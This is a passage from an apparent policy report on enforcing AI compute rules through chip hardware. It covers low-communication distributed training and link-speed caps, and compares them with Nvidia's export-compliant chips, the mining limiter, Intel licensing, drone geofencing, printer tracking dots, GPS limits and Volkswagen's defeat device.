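For restrictions between chips, researchers have gone beyond simulation. In ordinary training, copies of a model average their gradients after every step, which is why a link cap slows it so badly. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method that exchanges data far less often. The name is short for "distributed low-communication", and the method repeats four steps:

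1. Every group of chips starts with the same weights, θ.
2. Each group trains its own copy for *H* steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. Group *i* ends up with weights θᵢ.
3. The groups calculate how far each copy has moved and average the results. With *k* groups, the average is Δ = (1/*k*) × Σ(θ − θᵢ).
4. A second optimizer uses Δ to update θ, and every group continues from the new θ.

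Suppose two groups start with a weight at 1.00, and after 500 steps one has lowered it to 0.90 and the other to 0.80. The average decrease is 0.15, so simple averaging would give 0.85. DiLoCo's second optimizer also has momentum, so it carries over part of the change from earlier rounds. If those rounds lowered the weight too, the new value will be somewhat different from 0.85. Douillard and colleagues found that using this optimizer worked better than simple averaging.

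The main experiment used eight groups, exchanging data every 500 steps, to train a model with 150 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text, so lower is better. Ordinary training with the same compute reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. Ordinary training did better, at 14.72, when it took eight times as many steps in sequence, but this took eight times as long.

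Exchanging less often did some harm, raising perplexity by 2.9 percent when the interval between exchanges grew from 50 steps to 1,000. Adding groups brought diminishing returns. Going from eight groups to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. This matters for a link cap because small pods would force a developer to divide a large run among many groups.

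DiLoCo reduces the total amount of data exchanged, but each exchange is still large and comes all at once. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a later paper with tests on models of up to about a billion parameters, describes this exchange as "bandwidth-heavy" and vulnerable to slow or failing machines. A bandwidth cap limits how fast data can move, so it would slow the run during these bursts.

### How the penalty changes with size

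In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Charles, Teston and colleagues at Google tested whether the method still works for larger models. They trained models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters, using one to eight copies and an exchange every 30 steps. They measured loss, which, like perplexity, is lower when a model predicts text better.

With eight copies of the model, DiLoCo's loss at the smallest model size was 3.9 percent higher than in ordinary training, but at 2.4 billion parameters it was only 1.1 percent higher. With two copies, DiLoCo was slightly better than ordinary training at 2.4 billion parameters and above.

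A 1.1 percent difference in loss sounds negligible, but reducing loss is expensive. In the formula that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, loss falls in proportion to the model's size raised to the power −0.0953. They also increased the training text in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of the size. To make up the difference between losses of 2.351 and 2.326, a developer would need to multiply compute by

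(2.351 / 2.326)^(2 / 0.0953) ≈ 1.25.

Eight copies therefore need about 25 percent more compute at that size, not counting time lost waiting for the links. With four copies at 10 billion parameters, the loss was 0.29 percent higher, which is equivalent to needing about 6 percent more compute.

The trend toward smaller penalties is not completely reliable. The fitted curves predict that four copies will do better than ordinary training well before 10 billion parameters, but the 10-billion-parameter model did slightly worse. Its penalty was also larger than the 0.18 percent at 4 billion parameters. The difference may be due to chance, or to the researchers predicting the settings for these two sizes instead of tuning them.

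Charles and colleagues also simulated the link speeds that much larger models would need. For a model with 405 billion parameters, ordinary training needs 126.5 gigabits per second between sites to keep the chips computing half the time, and 323.8 to keep them computing 95 percent of the time. With an exchange only every 100 steps, those requirements fall to 2 and 33.9 gigabits per second. The Commerce Department's proposed limit of 1 GB/s, or 8 gigabits per second, falls between these two lower figures, so a run with an exchange every 100 steps would take less than twice as long as it would without a cap. The simulation measures only time, and nobody trained the 405-billion-parameter model this way to see how good it would be.

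### The largest runs so far

Since then, several groups have trained larger models over real internet connections. The largest with full published results is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained it on 1.1 trillion tokens with up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run.

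The participants exchanged compressed updates every 30 steps. Of every 4,096 numbers in an update, each participant sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This is 146 times smaller than sending every number at 32 bits. Each participant kept what it had not sent and added most of it to its next update. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the GPUs were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The figure was 82.1 percent in the training of INTELLECT-1, an earlier model with 10 billion parameters.

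The reported link speeds look too low. Lidin and colleagues assume a maximum download speed of 500 megabits per second. With their compression, one update is about 2 GB, and each participant needs updates from up to 19 others. Downloading that much in 70 seconds would require more than 4 gigabits per second. The 500-megabit limit may apply to each GPU instead of each participant, which would roughly account for the difference.

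In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), Google researchers split each update into 24 pieces and sent one piece at every step to spread out the bursts of traffic. A central program merged whatever had arrived without waiting for slow or broken groups of chips. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens using eight groups. Its average score on text tests was 69.8, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training, and the method used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Google DeepMind (2026) also reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, connected by links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Those links are slower than the Commerce Department's limit, but a region can contain far more than 256 chips with fast links to each other.

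The table estimates the compute in these runs by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Tokens | Groups of chips | Compute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 10 billion parameters (2025) | 200 billion | 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | Loss 0.29 percent above ordinary training |
| Google, 5 billion parameters (2026) | 1 trillion | 8 | 3 × 10^22 FLOP | Text score 69.8, against 70.1 |
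| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters | 1 trillion | Up to 14 | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Computing 82.1 percent of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 1.1 trillion | Up to 20 | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Computing 94.5 percent of the time |

A public training run that ended in June 2026 was about the size of Google's. According to *Agora* (2026), the run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days, using 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP.

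The comparisons in the first two rows are the most informative because the researchers trained the same model both ways. Lidin and colleagues instead compare Covenant-72B with models that other developers trained in single data centers on different data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1 percent and Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6, although Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Llama 2 did better, scoring 84.3 percent to Covenant-72B's 80.6. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to get much more from the same compute, so matching it does not rule out a loss in performance from slow links.

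Other runs have gone worse. Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, scored 24.2 percent on MMLU, where guessing would score about 25. Its developers used a different method, which exchanges compressed data at every step, but Lidin and colleagues do not establish whether the method, the data or something else caused the low score. Covenant-72B's progress stalled late in the run until the team reduced the size of the shared updates, and low participation earlier on forced them to lengthen the schedule.

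### What a link cap would still cost

Covenant-72B makes it possible to estimate how the proposed caps would affect a real training method. Suppose each participant's GPUs form one pod, which must download 19 updates of 2 GB each after every 20 minutes of computing. Ordinary training of the same model would exchange about 274 GB after every 40-second step. The table shows how much longer each run would take if the chips sat idle during the exchange.

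| Cap on each pod | Exchange at every step | Covenant-72B's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB/s (Commerce Department) | 7.8 times as long | 3 percent longer |
| 125 MB/s (Lucid Computing) | 56 times as long | 25 percent longer |
| 1 MB/s (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | About 6,800 times as long | 32 times as long |

At this scale, the Commerce Department's cap would no longer have much effect. The strictest cap would still make the run impractical, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that it left enough bandwidth for ordinary inference on their small cluster. A regulator setting a cap today therefore has good reason to choose one much closer to theirs than to the 2023 proposal, despite the delays in loading models.

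A frontier run would slow down more than the table suggests, because it needs many more chips. A pod of 256 B200s would finish the same 20 minutes of computing in about 38 seconds. With 125 pods, each would then have to download 124 updates, or about 244 GB, which would take four minutes at 1 GB/s. A run that would otherwise take 90 days would take almost two years. A developer could exchange data less often, but both Google studies of the original method found that quality declines as the gaps get longer, although larger models seem to tolerate longer gaps.

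Having 125 copies would also make the model worse. Charles and colleagues fitted a formula in which loss rises with the number of copies to the power 0.0116. It predicts a loss 5.8 percent higher with 125 copies than with one, and making up the difference would take about three times as much compute. This estimate is rough at best, because their data stop at eight copies and the formula ignores the finding that the penalty shrinks as models grow. Still, it suggests that pod size may matter as much for a model's quality as for its training speed.

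Supporters of link caps can therefore reply that low-communication training reduces the penalty a cap imposes but doesn't remove it. A developer would still need more compute, time and engineering, and a country or company with few chips to spare might be unable to manage even a threefold increase in compute. But the penalty has been falling. INTELLECT-1 lost 18 percent of its time to communication, while Covenant-72B, a model seven times larger, lost 5.5 percent, though the teams also used different GPUs and networks.

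Companies not subject to a cap also have reasons to improve distributed training. Google's latest method is mainly meant to cope with broken hardware. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training that drops failed chips and continues. Ansari lists distributed training among the main threats to governing AI through compute. A cap fixed in hardware would have to remain effective despite several more years of this research.

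All of this evidence comes from training runs far smaller than those regulators want to control. Covenant-72B used about one twentieth of the EU's compute threshold and one two-hundredth of California's. DeepSeek trained a much larger model, but on H800 chips, whose links Nvidia had slowed only moderately. The experiments also mostly concern pretraining, the first and longest stage of learning from text. Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement learning too, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Generating attempts is inference, so a link cap would probably slow reinforcement learning less than pretraining, but none of these experiments measured this.

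## What happened to limits already built into commercial chips

Nvidia sold AI accelerators with capped links in China for about a year, the closest thing so far to a field trial of a link cap. Two other commercial limits resemble other enforcement designs. Some of Nvidia's gaming cards slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining, much as a chip with a built-in classifier might slow down training. Intel sold server processors with features that stayed off until the buyer loaded a signed license.

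### A link cap made for an export rule

In October 2022 the US government began requiring licenses to export the most powerful AI chips to China, and it intended to refuse most applications. The Commerce Department office in charge of export controls had to define these chips. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered a chip only if it met two conditions:

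1. It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, counting both directions and all its connections except those to memory.
2. It had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits scores 300 × 16 = 4,800.

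Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. The rule didn't cover a chip that failed either one, so Nvidia could keep the arithmetic at full speed and slow only the links. Chinese sellers were advertising the result, the A800, within a month of the rule's release, according to *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022). Its links ran at 400 GB/s, down from 600. The H800, a version of the H100, came later. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia cut its NVLink speed from 900 GB/s to 400 and also slowed its 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific computing but hardly for AI.

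| Chip | Performance score | NVLink speed | License needed under the 2022 rule | License needed under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | About 5,000 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | About 5,000 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 16,000 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 16,000 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |

The H800's total bandwidth was 528 GB/s, including 128 GB/s over PCIe, which was below the bandwidth limit. Nvidia could therefore export it to China without a license, even though its performance score was more than three times the threshold.

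The rule applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the forbidden link speed, so a cap that customers could remove with new software would not have exempted Nvidia's chip. Nvidia told Lee that nobody could program the A800 to exceed the limit, but did not explain in that statement how the cap worked. It is unclear from the 2022 wording whether a chip would count as programmable if a regulator could raise its cap later. A chipmaker that wanted to be sure its chip was exempt would have had reason to choose a cap that nobody could raise.

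The Bureau of Industry and Security defined a chip's link speed as the highest figure its maker claimed in a manual or brochure, so the definition did not depend on testing the hardware. This is much easier to run than attestation, because the government has to trust one large American company rather than every owner of a chip. It gives no protection against an owner who defeats the cap after the sale.

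### How DeepSeek trained on the slower chips

The best public evidence of what the capped chips could do comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s (DeepSeek, 2024). V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks called experts, and each token goes to the eight that suit it best, plus one additional expert that processes every token.

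The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, and its main stage covered 14.8 trillion tokens in about 54 days. At six operations per active parameter per token, that stage used about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a third of the EU's threshold and nearly seven times the compute of Covenant-72B, the largest of the training experiments over slow internet links.

Mixture-of-experts models need a lot of communication between chips. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens constantly had to travel to other servers and back. Without changes, the chips would have spent about as much time on communication as on calculation. DeepSeek dealt with this in three ways.

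First, it avoided tensor parallelism, in which several chips share each matrix multiplication and must keep exchanging partial results. Zhao and colleagues say tensor parallelism was inefficient at the H800's reduced NVLink speed.

Second, DeepSeek limited each token to experts in at most four servers. The token crossed the network once for each server, and the chips inside passed it to the right experts over NVLink. A token's eight experts could otherwise have been in eight different servers, so the limit halved the worst-case traffic between servers.

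Third, DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which lets a chip calculate with one batch of data while it sends and receives another. DeepSeek reports that most of the communication time overlapped with calculation.

During training, these methods used up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor cores for communication, leaving about 15 percent fewer for calculation. The cap caused only part of this loss, since chips with full-speed NVLink would also need some cores to manage network traffic. DeepSeek's engineers also had to write unusually low-level code, and the choice of experts for each token depended partly on how the cluster was wired.

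The chips nevertheless did useful work at 43.7 percent of their theoretical 16-bit speed. That figure somewhat overstates their efficiency, because DeepSeek did most of its multiplications at 8 bits, where the chip's theoretical speed is twice as high. DeepSeek did not repeat the run on H100s, so nobody can work out how much the cap slowed training. The slowdown was evidently small enough for DeepSeek to train a model that performed about as well as GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests.

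A shortage of chips may have mattered more than slow links. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could connect 16,384 GPUs, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. If DeepSeek had used eight times as many H800s with the same efficiency, it could have finished the main stage of training in about a week.

### Why this says little about a fixed set

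The H800's cap was almost the reverse of a fixed set, which slows only the traffic that leaves a pod. Nvidia slowed NVLink, which connects the eight GPUs within a server, but DeepSeek could still connect servers to each other with ordinary high-speed network cards. DeepSeek installed eight of these cards in each server, partly to make up for the slower NVLink.

Each GPU had one network card's worth of bandwidth, 50 GB/s in each direction. The Commerce Department's example of a fixed set would allow 1 GB/s for a pod of 256 chips, which is 12,800 times less per chip. DeepSeek's methods would not be enough under such a cap, because they hide or reduce communication within each training step, but every step still requires large exchanges. A developer would need low-communication training instead.

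The H800 shows that slow links within a pod can affect lawful work. A mixture-of-experts model has to send tokens between chips even to answer a user. Zhao and colleagues calculated the theoretical maximum speed for one arrangement, in which each chip holds a single expert. A user could receive at most 67 tokens per second with links of 50 GB/s, compared with about 1,200 on Nvidia's newer 72-GPU systems, whose links carry 900 GB/s in each direction.

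### Why the link test disappeared

In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in a summary that link speed was no longer a criterion, and cited public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the first rule's effect on national security. The bureau's new rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), adds that certain chips outside the old definition had turned out to be "nearly comparable" for training AI models.

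Under the new test, a data-center chip with a performance score of 4,800 or more needed a license no matter how slow its links were. That covered both the A800 and the H800. The department expected buyers to try to get around this rule by buying a larger number of smaller chips, so it also set a limit on performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 needed a license if its density was 5.92 or more. For example, a 300-square-millimeter chip with a score of 2,000 would need a license despite scoring below 4,800, because its density would be 6.7.

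Nvidia (2023) told investors on the day of the announcement that both chips would need licenses. The rule was due to take effect on November 17, but the government then applied it immediately to these and several other Nvidia chips, according to a company filing of October 24 reported by Fortune (2023). The A800 remained approved for the Chinese market for less than a year after it became public.

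The government's complaint was that chips could meet the cap and still be good at training, so it did not need to show that anyone had broken it. The cap used link speed as a proxy for usefulness in AI training, and a chip could comply after losing a third or half of its NVLink speed while keeping all of its speed at AI arithmetic. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, 14 months after the rule changed, and the model's results support the department's decision.

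Those results also show that the change had little effect on chips already in China. The new rule covered further exports, while the H800s in Chinese data centers kept working with the same cap. The chips sent the US government no record of what they were used to train. The details of V3's training are public because DeepSeek chose to publish them.

### A limiter that recognized cryptocurrency mining

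HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* supposed that Nvidia had used an "LHR-like" lock on the A800. LHR stands for Lite Hash Rate, Nvidia's label for gaming cards with a limit on cryptocurrency mining. Whether or not the two locks were technically similar, the mining limiter is useful evidence because, unlike the A800's cap, it had to recognize what the owner was doing.

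In early 2021, people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. Miners earn new coins by repeating a known calculation as fast as possible. In February, Nvidia released the RTX 3060, which detected Ethereum's calculation and ran it at about half speed, while games ran normally. Nvidia soon put similar limiters in other gaming cards and sold miners a separate line of products. Mining remained legal, and Nvidia's aim was to get miners and gamers to buy different cards.

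The limiter depended on the chip, its firmware and the driver, the software through which a computer's operating system controls the card. Nvidia said these three parts checked one another so that users could not simply remove the limit. A month after the launch, Nvidia released a test driver containing code meant for internal development that switched off the limiter on some cards. The company withdrew the driver, but users had already copied it, and the cards accepted it because it was a genuine Nvidia driver. Nvidia later sold revised cards that required newer software, but this did not change the cards people already had.

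By May 2022, mining software could restore the cards' full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and in October Nvidia removed the limiter with a driver update.

The failure of Nvidia's mining limiter is discouraging for proposals to build a chip that detects forbidden training by itself. Nvidia had to detect only one specific, publicly documented calculation, which is far easier than telling all training from all inference. It also controlled the chip, the firmware and the official driver. The limiter still lasted little more than a year against miners with ordinary consumer hardware and a financial motive. Once one group had written software to defeat it, other miners only had to download it.

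The driver mistake shows that any design relying on signed software, not just a classifier, is exposed to the signer's errors. Neither secure boot nor anti-rollback protection would have helped much here, because the driver was genuine and miners had no reason to install a newer one.

Nvidia may still have been satisfied, because the shortage was temporary and even partial protection for a year could have left more cards for gamers. The final update was also easy to carry out, since it gave owners something they wanted. A regulator tightening a limit could not expect the same cooperation.

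### Paid features behind a signed license

Intel On Demand resembles the licensing designs more closely. Intel introduced it with a generation of Xeon server processors in January 2023. Some of these processors contained circuits for tasks such as encrypting, compressing and moving data, which customers could pay to activate after buying the hardware. Activation works as follows:

1. The customer buys a license for a particular processor from Intel or a server company.
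2. Software on the server writes a key certificate into the processor's permanent memory.
3. The software writes the license there too, and the processor uses the certificate to check that the license is genuine.
4. If the check succeeds, the feature becomes available after someone switches the server off and on again.

The processor checks the license without contacting Intel. The seller has to know which processor the license is for, as in Petrie's firmware design, but activation does not reveal what the customer runs on it.

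For customers who pay by use, Intel's processor can also produce a certificate that records how much they have used the paid features. Software on the server reads the certificate, and the customer or a service company can pass it on for billing. Much of the same hardware therefore supports both local enforcement, through one-time activation, and usage reporting, through metered billing. The customer's contract determines which applies.

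It is unclear how many customers bought licenses through Intel's On Demand program or what Intel plans to do with it. The program is therefore better evidence that a chipmaker can build license checks into mass-produced processors than that buyers will accept them.

Intel's one-time license also avoids the hardest parts of offline licensing. It does not run out, so the processor does not need a new one after a restart, and loading it twice gains the customer nothing. Petrie's design needs scarce fuses or a new request at every start to stop customers from gaining by reusing a license. If an Intel license fails to arrive, the server still works without the extra feature, whereas an AI chip stops if its license fails to arrive.

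### What an attacker had to gain

Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker: companies, well-funded groups outside government, and states. The three commercial limits mainly had to withstand companies and individual miners. China's government presumably had the means to attack the H800's cap, but it had little reason to try. Removing the cap completely would have made NVLink 2.25 times as fast on each modified chip, and DeepSeek got good results by changing its software instead. The cap's apparent survival is therefore weak evidence that it was hard to defeat.

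Defeating an AI license would be worth much more, because the attacker would gain the use of an entire accelerator. At an assumed price of $30,000 per chip, a cluster of 32,000 would be worth almost $1 billion. Petrie wants his security blocks to withstand a secret project with about that budget. Neither Nvidia nor Intel claimed that level of protection for these products.

Chipmakers' incentives may carry over more directly. Nvidia slowed the A800's links enough to fall outside the export rule but did not reduce its arithmetic speed, as any company trying to sell the best legal product would. If governments exempt chips with built-in limits from export controls, chipmakers will probably offer the weakest limit that qualifies. The regulator would have to know in advance how tight a limit must be to prevent the training that worries it, which the Commerce Department misjudged in 2022.

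It can also be hard to find out whether a limit has failed. The mining limiter's defeat became public because miners wanted to share or sell their software, whereas a government that unlocked its own chips would keep quiet. Ansari argues that hardware for enforcing AI rules should make tampering visible to inspectors, as in nuclear verification, because preventing it entirely is unrealistic. The A800 and H800 came with no such inspections, so a customer could have removed the cap without leaving a public trace.

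## Silent enforcement and reporting in drones, printers, cars and satellite receivers

Drones, printers and satellite receivers have had built-in limits for much longer than AI chips. Drone and printer makers have also tried devices that identify themselves and leave enforcement to people. Volkswagen's diesel cars raise a different problem, because the manufacturer itself used hidden software to get around a rule.

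### Drones that would not enter forbidden zones

DJI, the world's largest drone maker, introduced no-fly zones in 2013. Its drones used satellite navigation to compare their position with a stored map of restricted zones, such as airports, prisons and government buildings, and would not fly into them. They could do this without sending anyone a report.

DJI set this rule itself. Fortune (2015) reported that Senator Chuck Schumer wanted to require this technology, called geofencing, in every drone sold in America, but his bill stalled and the industry acted voluntarily. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not require geofencing, according to its statement in Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports*.

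Pilots often had lawful reasons to fly in these zones, such as surveying a building site beside an airport. The FAA's automated system could approve such a flight immediately, but the pilot also had to apply to DJI for an unlocking license and wait for someone to review the application. Colorado's guidance for emergency services, *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, included a sample letter asking DJI to unlock all of an agency's drones. DJI learned from these applications who wanted to fly in restricted zones, so the exemptions brought back some of the reporting that the blocks had avoided.

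On January 13, 2025, DJI replaced the restricted zones in the United States with warnings that pilots can ignore, as it had in Britain and several EU countries during 2024. DJI (2025) explained that aviation authorities now had their own maps and rules, and that Remote ID, which makes drones broadcast their identity, had made enforcement much easier. It also wanted to spare businesses and rescue services the wait for a license, and to replace its own airport zones, which did not always match the FAA's. The old system did stop drones from flying, although DJI now describes it as a tool for education, never for enforcement.

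Pilots received the new map by connecting the flight app to the internet and accepting an update. They had good reason to accept it, as owners of Nvidia cards did with the driver that removed the mining limiter.

It is unclear whether the change led to more dangerous flights. DJI reported no evidence of increased risk in Europe. However, an earlier study described by AVweb found geofencing "relatively ineffective" unless it restricted flight, so warnings alone probably deter few pilots. *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (Wallace, Rice and colleagues, 2025), a study for the FAA, predicted more flights into protected areas, but its data end before the change. During the 2026 World Cup, authorities seized drones and charged pilots for flying too close to events. One pilot was trying to film a church in Houston, according to *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close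 to World Cup events* (Skores, 2026). The old zones might have stopped him, but pilots also broke flight restrictions while DJI was still blocking flights.

DJI has since lost the ability to get new models approved for sale in the United States. The Federal Communications Commission based that decision on a national security finding, according to Richter (2026) in *Autonomous Akin Update*.

### Drones that broadcast their identity

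The FAA chose reporting over blocking. Under its 2021 rule, most drones must broadcast a serial number or temporary session number, their position, altitude and speed, and the position of the control station, which shows where the pilot is. According to the *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2021), the FAA expected drones to use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so that most phones within range could receive the message. The rule exempts drones weighing up to 0.55 pounds (250 grams), except those flown under rules that require registration, such as those for commercial pilots.

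The FAA dropped its original plan to make drones report over the internet as well as broadcasting, according to the American Association of Airport Executives' *Regulatory Alert*. The broadcasts therefore don't automatically create a central record of flights. To find the owner's name, someone has to be near enough to receive the signal and have access to the FAA's registration database.

The authorities were slow to use the system. DRONELIFE (2024) reported that the FAA postponed full enforcement from September 2023 to March 2024. In June 2024, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Drones* (2024) that the local police agencies it contacted knew little about Remote ID. By January 2026, the FAA had built an interface for looking up registrations, but GAO still lists its recommendation for a Homeland Security app as open. Drone owners were also slow to adopt Remote ID. Wallace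 and colleagues report that in April 2025 only 50 percent of commercial registrations and 31 percent of recreational ones included Remote ID equipment.

Even so, the broadcasts gave researchers evidence they could not have gotten from a silent block. Wallace and colleagues placed receivers in Indiana and Florida and compared 1,120 flights near three airports with the FAA's automated approvals. They could match only about a third of the flights to one. The other pilots may have had a different kind of permission or no permission.

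In July 2024 the receivers also picked up two DJI drones in Indianapolis during a temporary flight ban for a VIP visit. DJI still used its no-fly zones at the time. Wallace and colleagues suspected that one belonged to the police, but the other's position made a security role seem unlikely. The FAA had issued the final notice, which corrected the times in an earlier one, less than two hours before the ban began. A drone that enforces such a ban by itself needs the new map in time, and nothing in the drone will reveal the failure if the map doesn't arrive.

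Some rules are unsuitable for geofencing. In January 2026 the FAA banned drones within 3,000 feet horizontally of Department of Homeland Security vehicles, including the unmarked cars of immigration agents. To enforce the ban through geofencing, the government would have had to send every drone the locations of those unmarked cars. A photojournalist sued because pilots could not check in advance where the cars were, and the FAA withdrew the ban (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2026, *Journalist's lawsuit prompts FAA to abandon no fly zone near DHS vehicles*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has since joined a brief asking the court to strike the ban down formally (Cope, 2026, *D.C. Circuit Must Vacate a Drone Flight Restriction*).

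### Printers that block banknotes and printers that mark pages

In 2000, central banks began developing a system to deter home counterfeiting. They hide a digital watermark in a banknote's design, and participating companies build a detector into their scanners, printers or software. When the detector finds the watermark, the device stops the job and alerts the user, according to Currency News. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), which operates the system, represents 36 central banks and note printers.

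Central banks supplied the detector for free, and manufacturers adopted it voluntarily. The public learned about it mainly by encountering it. In January 2004, reporters found that a new version of Adobe Photoshop, on sale since October, would not open images of currency. The US Federal Reserve declined to say how many companies were participating, citing confidentiality agreements, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004).

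CBCDG's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the detector does not track what people do with their equipment. The document cites independent tests but does not name the tester, so owners mostly have to trust this claim.

The detector also blocks some legal copies, because it responds to the watermark regardless of why someone is copying the note. In the United States, for example, an advertiser may print one side of a banknote if the picture is much smaller or larger than the real note. Lawful users can ask a central bank for approved images or use equipment without the detector.

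Central banks can find out about failures without any data from the printers, because counterfeit notes end up in shops and banks, where experts can examine them. If a central bank puts the same watermark in a new banknote, existing detectors should recognize it without an update. But if counterfeiters learned to remove the watermark, central banks would need manufacturers to change the detectors, and many people would keep their old printers.

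Many color laser printers also print a pattern of tiny yellow dots on every page, nearly invisible to the naked eye, that encodes the manufacturer, the printer's serial number, and the date and time. The EFF decoded the pattern used in one Xerox series, a 15-by-8 grid of dots that holds up to 14 seven-bit numbers, according to Schneier's *Secret Forensic Codes in Color Laser Printers*. Anyone who obtains the page and knows the code can read this information, without the printer transmitting anything.

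No published law appears to require the dots. According to Sophos News, government documents obtained by the EFF suggest that all the major manufacturers may have agreed to include some form of tracking. The printer marks a lawful user's school worksheet in the same way as a forged document. The dots became widely known again after Reality Winner, an American intelligence contractor, leaked a classified report in 2017. The dots showed when the report was printed and on which device, and according to Sophos News (2018) they were one of many possible clues that led to her arrest.

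Outsiders have had to work out for themselves how the tracking works and how it changes. In *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018), researchers at TU Dresden examined 1,286 pages from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and found previously unknown patterns. They also released software that hides the dots. Manufacturers could introduce another kind of mark in their next models without telling buyers.

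These two systems affect privacy very differently, but an ordinary owner could not have told from the outside which one a printer contained. Nor could an ordinary owner of an AI chip tell from the outside whether its maker had kept a promise that the chip would enforce a rule without keeping records.

### Satellite receivers with speed and height limits

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position and speed from radio signals. Missiles can use this information for guidance, so governments control the export of receivers that work at very high speeds. American export rules long covered receivers designed to work above 60,000 feet (about 18 kilometers) and at 1,000 knots (515 meters per second) or more. Hobbyists still call these the CoCom limits, after the committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War.

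The current limit comes from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries. It covers receivers that are made for use in aircraft and work above 600 meters per second, at any height. American export regulations use the same speed. To keep an ordinary receiver outside the controls, a manufacturer can program it to stop giving a position above that speed. The receiver already measures its own speed and height, so it needs no license, map or outside help. It has no transmitter, so it cannot report anything.

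Even this simple rule causes trouble for lawful users. The old American wording required a receiver to exceed both limits, but some manufacturers made their products stop at either one. A weather balloon at 25 kilometers may be drifting at only 20 meters per second, yet such a receiver will stop reporting its position, and the owner may lose the balloon. Balloonists share lists of suitable receivers, and some models have a high-altitude mode users can switch on. Satellite builders have a harder problem, because a satellite in low orbit travels at more than 7,000 meters per second. They need receivers without these limits, which can require an export license.

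If a satellite receiver shuts off when it shouldn't, its user loses the signal and quickly notices, but nobody automatically learns when a receiver keeps working in a missile. Free software can also process raw satellite signals on general-purpose radio hardware without any limit, so the rule now mainly stops people who rely on finished products. When governments dropped the height limit, they changed what manufacturers could export, but receivers already sold kept their old limits unless the manufacturer issued new firmware.

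### How road tests exposed Volkswagen

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits these emissions from cars and has traditionally used laboratory tests to approve new models. In these tests, the car runs on rollers through a known driving pattern. Volkswagen wrote software that detected the test from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. The software turned the emission controls up during the test and down on the road.

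American law prohibits such software, called a defeat device. A manufacturer may reduce emission controls in some conditions, for example to protect the engine from damage, but it has to disclose this to the regulator, which Volkswagen did not do. The cars' owners were not trying to evade the rule and had no way to notice that their cars broke it.

In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads, using portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the road as well.

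Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and offered a software update in December 2014. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. The company did not admit that it had used a defeat device until September 2015, after regulators held back approval of the 2016 models. The EPA's first public notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen later put the worldwide number at up to 11 million. In 2017, the European Union began requiring new models to be road-tested with portable instruments.

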